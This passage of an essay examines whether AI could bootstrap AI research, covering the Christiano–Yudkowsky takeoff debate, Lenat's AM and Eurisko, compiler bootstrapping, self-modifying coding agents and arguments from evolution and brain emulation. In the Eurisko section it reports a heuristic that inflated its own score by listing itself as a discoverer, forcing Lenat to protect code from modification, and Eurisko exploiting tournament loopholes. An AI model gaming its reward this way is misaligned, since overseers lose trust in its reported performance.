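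If he is right, people don't have to build the first machine unaided. They build an AI that helps a little with AI research, use it to build one that helps more, and continue from there. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives an example of such a series. Early systems like Codex, OpenAI's programming model, speed up research slightly. Later ones might help choose the settings for a training run, and AIs close to human level could eventually do most of the research. In an exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano proposed measuring how well AI can make further AI progress without human input, and he expected this ability to improve continuously.

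The mediocre AI in this scenario doesn't have to keep the process going by itself, as a seed AI would, because people still do whatever it can't. AI₀ becomes a mixed team of people and programs. Since the makers get better as their tools do, the first machine may not arrive on any particular day. Chalmers's argument is compatible with this, because he allowed AI₁ to be any AI above human level that is more intelligent than its creator.

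In a published discussion of the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky accepted that there would be earlier and weaker systems, but he didn't think this was very informative. The first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction had almost done so an hour earlier. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these weren't aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent more slowly. Yudkowsky thought that AI might be mediocre at self-improvement for a month, or even an hour, before it became great at it.

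Yudkowsky's main comparison was with the neutrons in a reactor. When a neutron splits an atom, it releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one. If a reactor starts with a thousand neutrons and the factor is 0.999, the expected number after ten thousand generations is less than one. If the factor is 1.001, the expected number is about 22 million. Two nearly identical reactors can therefore behave very differently, and Yudkowsky thought the same would be true of two AIs if each improvement led, on average, to slightly less than one further improvement in one AI and slightly more than one in the other.

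The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction is a good reply to anyone who expects small changes in design to have small effects, but it leaves out the people, who keep making improvements of their own. Physicists can put a steady source of neutrons beside a reactor in which each neutron produces, on average, k new ones, where k is below one. Each neutron from the source then leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons. That is two if k is 0.5, ten if it is 0.9 and a hundred if it is 0.99. If AI research works in a similar way, an AI whose improvements each led to 0.9 more on average could never improve itself for long, but it would contribute nine improvements for every one that people made, so it could do most of the work of building the first machine.

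Yudkowsky also objected that a system with nineteen of the twenty crucial insights might not have 95 per cent of the ability. Chimpanzees, he argued, have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's technology, yet they are nowhere near able to travel to the Moon. If AI is like this, an AI's factor might stay close to zero until the last insight arrives, and people would have to find all twenty by themselves. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers try to make every AI useful. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, because humans still prove that a fairly small change to a brain can hugely change what it can do.

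Events since 2021 favour Christiano's view that there is a mediocre stage, since AI has helped with AI research for years without being able to take it over. *Lossy self-improvement* describes AI research as "becoming much easier in many ways" but denies that this will lead to a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky may still be right that a threshold lies ahead, and Christiano didn't rule one out. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

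Larson might say that all this assumes the present approach can reach the first machine, and that a new approach would have to start again. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1*, a later post in the same debate, argued that Christiano's reasoning would apply to a new approach too. The commenter expected that long before anyone could use the new approach to train a superintelligence on a single gaming computer, someone with a far bigger cluster of machines would probably use a cruder form of it to automate large parts of AI research. That is plausible if more computing power can make up for a cruder method. But the argument only covers how a new approach would develop once somebody had it, so it doesn't answer Larson's complaint that nobody has one.

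### Steps that nobody can take

Christiano claims that if there is ever an AI that is great at improving AI, a mediocre one will come first. That doesn't mean a great one will follow the mediocre one. Similarly, most people who can run a mile in five minutes will never run it in four, even though everyone who can run it in four could once run it in five.

Nuclear reactors also illustrate this. As Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago added layers of graphite and uranium, they measured the neutrons and could predict roughly which layer would start a chain reaction. With natural uranium and ordinary water, the multiplication factor would also have risen as the reactor grew, but it would have levelled off below one, so no reactor of that kind can sustain a chain reaction at any size. Fermi could trust his prediction because he had a theory of neutrons. Nobody has a comparable theory of what makes AI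 good at AI research, so a rising trend in that ability could either cross the threshold for self-sustaining improvement or level off below it.

No one has proved that any step in the chain is impossible. The logician Selmer Bringsjord tried, using the mathematical theory of what computers can compute. He argued that ordinary AI can never lead to superintelligence because an ordinary computer can never create a machine that computes things no ordinary computer can. Chalmers replied that superintelligence doesn't require such a machine. If human brains are within the range of ordinary computation, so are the minds of mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that Einstein was near the limit of what such computation can achieve.

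Without a proof either way, Ana has to estimate how likely each step is, and a long series of easy steps can look easier than it is. If each step has an independent 95 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing ten steps is about 60 per cent, and the chance of completing twenty is about 36 per cent. Splitting a step in two leaves the whole task just as hard unless finishing the first half helps people with the second. Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect such help, which a list of stages alone doesn't provide.

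A forecaster can always name another stage, such as an AI that does half the research, between one that does a tenth and one that does all of it. Scenarios such as AI 2027 give their stages names and dates, and the names make a forecast easier to follow and check. But "an AI that does half the research", like Good's "ultraintelligent machine", is a description, and someone still has to find out how to build it.

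## Programs that were meant to improve themselves

Researchers have tried to build self-improving programs since the field of AI began. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, listed self-improvement among its seven topics. The programs that followed often did well for a while and then stopped improving. Hall reported in 2007 that many researchers had generalized from this record, using the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the belief that a machine could keep improving itself without limit.

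The bootstrap fallacy is about what happens after somebody switches on a self-improving program, whereas Ben asks how people make the first machine. The record of such programs still matters to his objection, because if they all stall at a low level, Ana can't rely on a modest one to grow into the first machine.

Hall thought the early programs were of two kinds. Some learned from experience, but only within an area their programmers had chosen. Others could handle many areas, but "learned" only when somebody programmed them. AM and Eurisko, the two programs that researchers cited most often in connection with the fallacy, also came closest to avoiding it.

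### AM and Eurisko

In *AM*, Douglas Lenat (1976) described a program of the same name that looked for interesting ideas in elementary mathematics. It started with 115 simple concepts, such as equality and the union of two sets, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Each concept had about 25 slots for its definition, examples, generalisations and so on, most of them empty at first. AM kept a list of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, with reasons for doing each. It repeatedly took the task with the best reasons and applied the relevant heuristics. Sometimes this produced a new concept, with its own slots to fill in.

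*The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1981) gives a simple example of such a rule: if an operation takes two inputs of the same kind, try using the same input for both. This turns multiplication into squaring and addition into doubling. Another heuristic is to look for inputs that give an operation an extreme result. When the operation is listing a number's divisors, this heuristic picks out the numbers with very few divisors, including the primes.

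AM began without any concept of number. It arrived at counting, multiplication and prime numbers, and conjectured that every whole number above one is a product of primes in only one way. It didn't try to prove anything, and Lenat acknowledged that it found nothing on its own that was new to mathematicians. Still, a few hundred rules of thumb produced a lot before the discoveries dwindled.

Lenat later offered an explanation for both the success and the stall. AM defined its concepts in short pieces of LISP code and made new concepts by altering and combining that code. Many mathematical ideas take only a line or two of LISP, so a small change to a useful definition often gave another useful definition. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set whose members are all sets gives the definition of a list whose members are all lists. But as AM built on its own discoveries,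 the definitions grew to half a page, and small changes to them rarely produced anything useful. AM also needed new heuristics for the new subjects it reached. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown considered AM's inability to find them its ultimate limitation.

Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, rebuilt parts of these programs at MIT and found another fault. A discovery program must be able to build new concepts from those it has already found, but one of AM's most important heuristics produced a concept that the heuristic couldn't use again. It took AM from lists to numbers by replacing every item in a list with the same mark, so that any two lists of five items became identical and a row of five marks could serve as the number five. But the heuristic worked by recognising differences in the structure of lists, and the rows of marks had too little structure left, so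 it ran once and was never useful again. The idea that the rows of marks were numbers also came from Lenat, who gave them that name.

These explanations are compatible, but nobody tested them properly at the time. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" because researchers had not done follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed.

Lenat's remedy was a new program, Eurisko, that could work on its own heuristics. It treated a heuristic as another kind of concept, which other heuristics could modify. Lenat admitted in *EURISKO* that the first results were terrible, because each heuristic contained long blocks of code and almost any change broke it. Over six years he divided the heuristics into many small parts, and the average length of a part fell from 60 lines to three. Changes then began to produce useful rules. In one case Eurisko loosened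 the conditions for using a heuristic by replacing an "and" with an "or". The new version turned out to be a mistake, so Eurisko deleted it and made a rule against that kind of change, a small but real improvement in its ability to improve itself.

Eurisko became famous for winning a tournament of the war game Traveller in San Mateo, California, on the July 4 weekend of 1981. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that each player had to design a fleet of spaceships within an imaginary budget of a trillion credits. Most entrants brought about twenty ships with one huge gun each. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical first exchange of fire, it lost about fifteen ships and destroyed five, which left 81 against 15. Eurisko won again the next year after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat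 recognised that it had found loopholes in the rulebook and discovered little about real naval warfare.

Eurisko used about 1,300 hours of computing time on the fleet. Roughly every twelve hours, Lenat went through the results, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded ones he liked. He divided the credit about 60/40 in his own favour and thought that neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone. Without new guidance from people, Eurisko might have wasted enormous amounts of time on rules that a person could see were wrong.

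Eurisko was less successful in mathematics. After about 500 hours it had considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 were interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory. Whenever Eurisko changed the code that controlled its own operation, it introduced a bug. Lenat also found that one new heuristic had quickly reached almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture. He had to put part of the code where Eurisko couldn't change it.

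Eurisko improved its ability to improve, but not by enough to keep going without Lenat. In Yudkowsky's reactor comparison, each improvement led to less than one further improvement on average, and Lenat was the steady outside source of new ones. Researchers may now be able to check this. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame described finding both programs in a public archive in 2023, after Lenat's death. Another programmer has since run Eurisko almost unchanged.

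### The compiler that improves itself once

It is hard to determine why Eurisko stalled. In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, Chiang gives a simpler example in which the improvement ends for an obvious reason.

A compiler is a program that translates the code programmers write, called source code, into instructions that a computer can run. Suppose a programmer has a compiler, CompilerZero, that works slowly and produces slow programs. She writes the source code for a better one and has CompilerZero translate it. The result is CompilerOne, which produces fast programs but is itself slow, because CompilerZero produced it. She then gives CompilerOne its own source code, and it produces CompilerTwo, which is fast and produces fast programs. Programmers call this technique bootstrapping and have used it since the 1960s.

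To put made-up numbers on it, suppose CompilerOne takes ten seconds to translate its own source code and CompilerTwo takes four. If she gives CompilerTwo the same source code, she might hope for a CompilerThree that takes two seconds. But she gets another copy of CompilerTwo. CompilerOne and CompilerTwo follow the same source code, so they produce the same translation of anything she gives them, and differ only in how long they take. If S is the source code and C(S) is what compiler C makes of it, then:

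- C₀(S) = C₁
- C₁(S) = C₂
- C₂(S) = C₂

The example shows that a program can produce a better version of itself without being able to do it again. CompilerTwo runs faster than CompilerOne but is no better at making compilers, so the process is not recursive self-improvement. The gain came from the ideas the programmer put into S. Chiang points out that compilers have improved enormously since the 1960s, and that people made all of those improvements.

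The comparison with AI fails because a compiler only translates source code into a program that does what the code specifies. If it produces anything else, it has a bug. An AI that designs AI would instead rewrite S. If it found a better version, it could compile that version to get a better compiler than CompilerTwo, and then look for another. Chiang may be right that finding a better version would take a breakthrough, but the compiler example is no evidence for that, because compilers do not search for better source code.

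Chiang also used compilers to argue that generality is hard to optimise. A compiler for Halide, a language only for processing images, can produce code as good as or better than what an expert writes by hand, because its designers knew what the programs would be for. But Halide lacks the features needed to write a compiler, so a Halide compiler can't compile itself. General-purpose compilers can compile themselves, but they have trouble matching human experts. Chiang thought AI had the same problem. The AI programs he described played chess or answered quiz clues. He wanted some reason to believe that anyone could endlessly optimise a program for situations nobody had foreseen.

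Language models have weakened this argument, because the same training has made them better at translation, programming and mathematics. Superintelligence also doesn't require endless optimisation. A blogger's reply, *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, accepts that there may be a limit to how general an intelligence can be, but says there is no reason for that limit to be near the human level. The reply also gives little reason to think the limit is far above us.

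### Is there a threshold?

Ana can accept that AM, Eurisko and compilers all stopped improving and reply that they were too simple. Perhaps every self-improving program stalls below some threshold of ability, but one above it can continue. Hall called the level above this threshold "universality", meaning that a program there can improve itself without limit. He distinguished this from human-level AI. If people can make an AI as intelligent as themselves, that AI can presumably make another, but the series could go on for ever without any increase in intelligence.

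The idea of such a threshold goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the 1940s how a machine could build something as complicated as itself. Living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over many generations some of their descendants have become more complicated. A machine tool, however, is usually much more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that each generation of machines would be simpler than the last. Von Neumann concluded that there was a complexity barrier, below which machines can build only simpler machines and above which they can build machines as complicated as themselves or more so.

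He worked out how a machine above the barrier could reproduce. It needs four things:

1. A constructor, which can build any machine from a written description of it.
2. A copier, which can duplicate any description.
3. A controller, which runs the constructor and then the copier, and puts the new copy of the description into the new machine.
4. A description of the constructor, the copier and the controller.

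Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine uses its description in two ways. The constructor follows it as a set of instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The description therefore doesn't have to include a description of itself, which would need to include a further description, and so on. If somebody adds the plan of an extra device to the description, the machine will build offspring that have the device and can pass it on, so they will be more complicated than their parent.

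This shows that "nothing can build its equal" is false, and that a modest change in a machine's design can make a large difference to what its descendants can become. But von Neumann's constructor builds whatever design it is given, however bad, and like CompilerTwo, it can't produce a better one. Reproduction therefore gives Ana a good example of a threshold, but it doesn't show that design has one. Hall offered reproduction only as an analogy, and suggested that the mind might contain something similar for building concepts.

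Hall then considered the evidence for and against universality. The evidence against it, he observed, is that animals learn a great deal but soon reach a ceiling. Chimpanzees will never create even a chimpanzee-level AI. People learn quickly in childhood and then slow down, and nobody has seen a person's intelligence grow exponentially. If no known intelligence can improve itself without limit, those who believe in universality have to explain how it could work.

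A more technical argument concerns inductive bias, which is a learner's tendency to prefer some explanations before it has seen much evidence. When someone points at a dog and says "dog", a child assumes the word means the whole animal and not its left ear. This bias lets the child learn the word from one or two examples, but it misleads the child when the word really does mean "ear". Weakening the bias lets a learner learn a wider range of things, but makes learning too slow for any difficult problem. According to this argument, no learner can therefore be both practical and completely general.

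Hall cited evolution as evidence on the other side. Evolution searches for useful changes to things it has already built, much as AM did, and the number of possible changes grows with every addition. It should therefore have stopped making progress at single-celled life. Since it didn't, Hall inferred that something in the way genes represent an organism keeps the search manageable, and that programmers might be able to copy it. This is encouraging for Ana, but evolution had billions of years and an enormous number of organisms to experiment on, so it may have succeeded even though its search was very inefficient.

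Hall found the scientific community the most convincing case. An individual scientist has a limited memory, gets set in her ways and eventually dies, but there seems to be no upper limit to what science as a whole can learn. A scientific community can also overcome the problem of inductive bias. Each scientist may have the wrong bias for a given problem, but a large community contains many different biases, and one of them will eventually fit. Hall's example was Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift against the orthodoxy of his field. If people can build one human-level AI, Hall reasoned, they can build a community of them that does what the scientific community does.

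He concluded that unlimited improvement is possible, but that one AI of average human intelligence probably wouldn't achieve it. People would first have to raise a community of human-level AIs to the level of research scientists. He expected this to make any takeoff slower than Vinge, Bostrom and others feared.

The weak point is the claim that science has no limit. Science has not stopped yet, but neither had AM in its first few hours. Scientists have also learned a great deal without making their own brains any better, so the history of science shows that knowledge can accumulate but is weaker evidence that intelligence can. Hall also predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Programming turned out to be one of the first skilled jobs that AI did well, which should make AI more useful for building its successors.

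### Civilisations and lone programmers

Chiang reached a similar view of science fourteen years later but drew a more pessimistic conclusion from it. His AI programmer lacks colleagues as well as talent. It works alone for the equivalent of a hundred years and may never have a breakthrough. Chiang thinks "recursive self-improvement" is real but happens to civilisations, not individuals.

Chiang points out that someone using Arabic numerals will beat someone using Roman numerals at long multiplication, but this doesn't make her more intelligent, just as a person with a wrench isn't stronger than a person with pliers. People today are probably no cleverer at birth than people were ten thousand years ago, but they inherit far better tools for thinking and can use them to invent more. The inventor of a tool may not be the one who gains most from it. Newton had to be very intelligent to invent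 calculus, but mostly other people used it to build new mathematics. James Watson and Francis Crick worked for decades after publishing the structure of DNA in 1953, but other people invented DNA sequencing and the polymerase chain reaction, which makes copies of DNA cheaply. Chiang concludes that even if Watson and Crick had been a hundred times faster, they would probably have achieved less than the world's molecular biologists did.

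If he is right, the first machine might have to be a society of AIs. Chiang asks how large a population one needs to recruit the staff of a Manhattan Project, and suggests that matching the innovation of the human race might take close to eight billion human-level AIs. That figure is far too high if a company can copy its best AI, but Hall's discussion of bias suggests that the copies would share the original's blind spots. If one physicist would have dismissed Wegener, a thousand copies of that physicist would have dismissed him too. A company might avoid this by training its AIs in different ways or giving them different problems, but it would have to do so deliberately.

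Neither author thinks a lone genius is a good model of the first machine. This fits Christiano's account of a gradual start, with people and AIs working together.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Since 2025, researchers have built self-improving programs around language models, which can write code that usually works. This removes the problem that crippled AM, whose small changes to long programs were nearly always useless. The best-known example, the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. It replaces that machine's proofs with tests, because in practice it is hardly ever possible to prove that a change is worthwhile.

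Their system improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that gives the model instructions and tools. The program is ordinary Python code, so the agent can edit it. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeatedly chooses one as a parent, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the records of its own tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and puts it in the archive if it can still edit code.

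The researchers started with a simple agent and let the process produce eighty new ones. On SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, this took about two weeks and raised the share of problems solved from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The best agents had better tools for viewing and editing files, and could make several attempts at a problem and use a model to choose the best. The improvements also worked with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent solved 19 per cent of problems and the improved one 59.5 per cent.

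A control experiment bears on the bootstrap fallacy. The researchers ran the same process but had the original agent make all the changes, so later agents were better programmers but never modified themselves. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. The full system did better, which is evidence that the improved agents were also better at making improvements. In another control, the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest agent. This also did worse than the full system, because one bad change spoiled everything built on it. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents. The archive kept such agents long enough for some to lead to better ones, much as Hall's scientific community preserves unpopular ideas long enough for some to prove useful.

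But people chose the tests and the rule for selecting parents, and the system could not change either. Nor could it change the language model it relied on for all its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues regarded the model's ability as a limit on the whole system and left open whether longer runs would continue to bring gains. By the end of 2025, newer models with little more than a command line were solving over 70 per cent of the SWE-bench problems. Much of the later progress therefore came from better language models, the part that the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change.

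The system also relied on the fact that rewriting an agent is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming gets better at rewriting itself. Getting better at poetry doesn't help an agent do this. A second program could improve the agent, but then one might want a third to improve the second, which is the kind of regress Spinoza described with hammers. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoided it by putting the part that does the task and the part that makes the improvements into a single program that can edit all of itself.

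They tried this on predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. Over a hundred rounds, the score on papers rose from 0 to 0.71. The first agent scored 0 only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and an existing system that people had designed scored 0.63. On the robot task, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.372, against 0.348 for a standard reward. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted by hand for these tasks did nearly as well, and the difference could have been chance. Some improvements carried over to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The program had given itself a memory and a way of tracking its performance, and these helped it produce better agents for that task. People again kept the language model and the tests fixed, and in the main experiments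 they also fixed the rule for choosing parents. The researchers said they had not shown unlimited or accelerating improvement.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two variations on this approach by other researchers. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a problem.

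A few systems change the model's own weights. In 2025 Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT had a small language model read a passage, write study notes and train on them, and then tested it on questions without the passage. It answered 39.7 per cent correctly at first. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward notes that led to better answers, and after two rounds the model answered 47 per cent correctly. People still supplied the passages, the questions and the training method. When the model studied one passage after another, it began to forget the earlier ones.

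AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has had more practical effect. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the system builds on the best. Among other things, it found a way to divide up large matrix multiplications that made one important part of Gemini's training software 23 per cent faster on average. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent, so Gemini models had helped to speed up the training of their own successors. People still chose the problem and wrote the test, and AlphaEvolve did not redesign Gemini.

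Google reported this as a single gain, not as the first of a series. If making a piece of software 23 per cent faster cut total training time by 1 per cent, that piece must have taken up only about 5 per cent of the total, which is the most AlphaEvolve could have saved by speeding it up. To go much further, it would have to find savings in many other parts of the process, or a better way to train.

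## Reasons to think people can build human-level AI without a blueprint

Even if Ben drops the charge of infinite regress, he can still ask how people could build a machine that designs AI when nobody has a blueprint for it. Ana might reply that people don't need one.

The AI researcher Igor Aleksander took Ben's side in a reply to Chalmers. He held that designing a system more intelligent than people would require complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology, an even stricter requirement than Allen and Greaves's. Chalmers answered that evolution, copying and learning could each produce human-level AI without much theory. But each method replaces the missing theory with something else, such as computing power or very detailed measurement, and may need an enormous amount of it. A method can therefore work in principle without supporting Ana's prediction of superintelligence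 within twenty years.

### Evolution had no blueprint

Chalmers states the argument from evolution in two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce human-level AI before long.

Evolution produced the human mind without planning ahead. Random changes appear in living things, and the ones that aid reproduction become common. Engineers can plan, so they should be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, since birds, bats and insects flew long before anybody built an aeroplane.

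Chalmers's second premise combines a claim about what people can do with a claim about when they will do it. What evolution did is good evidence for the first claim but little evidence for the second. Similarly, someone who watched a swallow in 1400 could have correctly concluded that things heavier than air can fly, but she would have been wrong to expect an aeroplane in her lifetime, and watching the swallow would not have helped her guess the century.

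*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two arguments from evolution. The first is that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so the problem can't be very hard, and engineers will find their own solution. The paper points out that this relies on optimism about engineers, which needs its own evidence. The second is that engineers could run evolution again on a computer, which takes much less cleverness but a lot of computing power. The paper estimates how much computing power this would take.

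Shulman and Bostrom began with the roughly 10¹⁹ insects alive today. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴ neurons, which they raised to 10²⁵ to allow for other animals. To repeat a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to simulate all these neurons a billion times faster than they work in nature. They estimated that this would require between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ arithmetic operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The least demanding neurons they describe need about one operation per second each, which would make the lower figure 10³⁴. The fastest computer of the time could perform 10¹⁶. They thought that even another century of Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, would not close the gap.

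Engineers wouldn't have to repeat all of evolution's work. They could select directly for intelligence, whereas much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as defences against parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. Shulman and Bostrom said that avoiding such waste might cut the computing requirement by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. If the requirement starts at 10³⁴, the largest of these savings would let a home computer do the job, but after the smallest it would still be too much for any computer on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the savings would be large enough for this version of the argument to work.

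### How lucky was evolution?

Both versions assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve. The fact that it evolved on Earth doesn't show this. Even if human-level intelligence appeared on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life, anyone who wondered how hard it was to evolve would live on a planet where it had evolved. The same would be true if it appeared on every second planet. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. Similarly, a reporter who interviews only lottery winners can't work out the odds of winning from the fact that everyone she meets has won.

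Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms and find that its number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

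Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as everybody in the rooms. After heads, all of them have a number up to 10, and after tails only one in a hundred does. Seeing that your number is 10 or lower therefore makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you see your number. The low number exactly cancels that advantage, so the probability of heads is one half.

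If the self-indication assumption is right, Ana has little to worry about. On that assumption, intelligence almost certainly evolves easily, because there would be vastly more observers like us if it did. But this conclusion hardly depends on biology. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if the biological evidence favoured extreme difficulty by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in the assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the assumption, but many people will see the bet as a reason to reject it.

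On the self-sampling assumption, our own existence doesn't help Ana, but other facts about evolution can. The selection effect guarantees that intelligence evolved among our ancestors, but not that it evolved anywhere else. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses separately evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also became clever independently of us. This convergent evolution is good evidence that getting from a simple nervous system to an animal that uses tools did not take an extraordinary fluke.

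This evidence leaves open whether the first and last steps towards human-level intelligence were lucky. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so the evolution of the neuron could have been the fluke. No other living species has reached human level, perhaps because the first species to get there stops the rest, but the last step may also be very unlikely. An octopus's brain might also be a dead end, as a chess program is for anyone who wants a machine that can do other things. The cases are not fully independent either. If crows and elephants could become clever only after an asteroid had removed the dinosaurs, they depended on the same luck as we did.

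Another clue is timing, which at first counts against Ana. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, and the planet will remain habitable for perhaps another 1.1 billion. The physicist Brandon Carter saw no reason to expect the typical time for intelligence to evolve to be close to how long a planet stays habitable. If it were usually much shorter, we would probably have appeared earlier. So he thought it was probably much longer and Earth had been very lucky.

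But Carter's model also limits how many hard steps evolution can have needed, where a hard step is one that would usually take longer than a planet's whole habitable period. If intelligence needs n hard steps, and a planet completes them all within its habitable period T, the chance that it completes them by an earlier time t is approximately (t/T)ⁿ. For Earth, t/T is 4.5/5.6, or about 0.8. With one hard step, the chance of finishing as early as Earth did is 80 per cent. With seven it is about 21 per cent, a figure Shulman and Bostrom take from Hanson, and with fifty it is less than one in 50,000. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

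The model limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. Hanson compares this to a burglar who has one hour to open several locks by trial and error, and we hear about him only if he succeeds. When he does, a lock that would normally take a million years takes about as long as one that would normally take ten hours. A single step with a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would therefore fit the timing.

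The geomicrobiologist Dan Mills and colleagues have since questioned whether there were any hard steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) proposes that complex cells, animals and people each appeared fairly soon after the Earth's surface became suitable for them. If so, humans arrived late because the Earth was slow to become suitable, and luck isn't needed to explain Carter's coincidence. Mills was cautious in Smithsonian Magazine's *Intelligent life may be more likely to exist on other planets*, saying that the transitions "may not have been hard". The proposal removes one reason to think evolution was lucky, but it doesn't rule luck out.

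Chalmers concluded that the argument from evolution should have only a secondary role, and that Ana's side should rely mainly on the argument that people could copy the brain. That argument avoids the selection effect because human brains already exist to be copied, however lucky evolution was to produce them.

### Copying a brain

Emulating a brain means reproducing its internal workings on a computer in enough detail that the copy behaves as the original would. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that an emulated brain would be human-level AI.

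Some philosophers reject the first or last of these claims. Roger Penrose holds that the brain does things no ordinary computer can, and John Searle holds that an emulation might have no real mind. Chalmers replies that even on Penrose's view the brain works by physical processes, which people might learn to use in a different kind of machine. Searle's objection doesn't help Ben much, because an emulation without a mind could still design AI if it did everything an AI researcher does. The claim that people will emulate a brain before long is much easier to doubt.

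In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) explain that to emulate a brain, people would have to scan it, turn the scan into a software model, and run the model on a big enough computer with a simulated body and surroundings. They thought, as Cannon later did, that people would have to know how each part of the brain behaves, but saw "little need for whole-system understanding". Similarly, someone can photocopy a page in a language she can't read, as long as the copier is sharp enough to keep the accents.

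Nobody knows how closely one must copy a brain to emulate it. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that details below some scale don't matter, just as one can emulate an old computer without simulating the electric currents in its chips. They listed eleven possible levels of detail, and in an informal poll, most experts at their workshop thought that one of three middle levels would be enough. The table shows these three levels and a much finer one. For each, it gives the operations per second needed to emulate a human brain and the years in which Sandberg and Bostrom expected a million dollars to buy that much computing power. The earlier year assumes that prices fall as fast as they had for supercomputers, and the later year assumes that they fall as fast as they had for ordinary computers.

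| What the model includes | Operations per second | Expected year |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire, and their connections | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| Concentrations of chemicals as well | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

A coarse model of the brain needs less computing power than a detailed one, but its builders have to know which details they can leave out. Builders who don't know this can include every detail and use more computing power instead. Simulating the brain at the level of single molecules would take 10²⁵ times as much computing power as simulating it at the level of firing neurons.

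These dates are only for the computers, and scanning has proved at least as hard. In September 2026 an international team published a map of a male fruit fly's brain and its connections, the largest so far of any complete brain. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), the map covers 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even with AI doing part of the work. At that rate, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take about 23 million years of labour.

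*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the cost of mapping a neuron had fallen from $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost more than $8 trillion. Most of the expense is in checking the computer's tracing by hand. *Building Brains on a Computer*, by Schons, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking the tracing another $7–21 billion. If AI could do the checking reliably, the cost could fall a long way.

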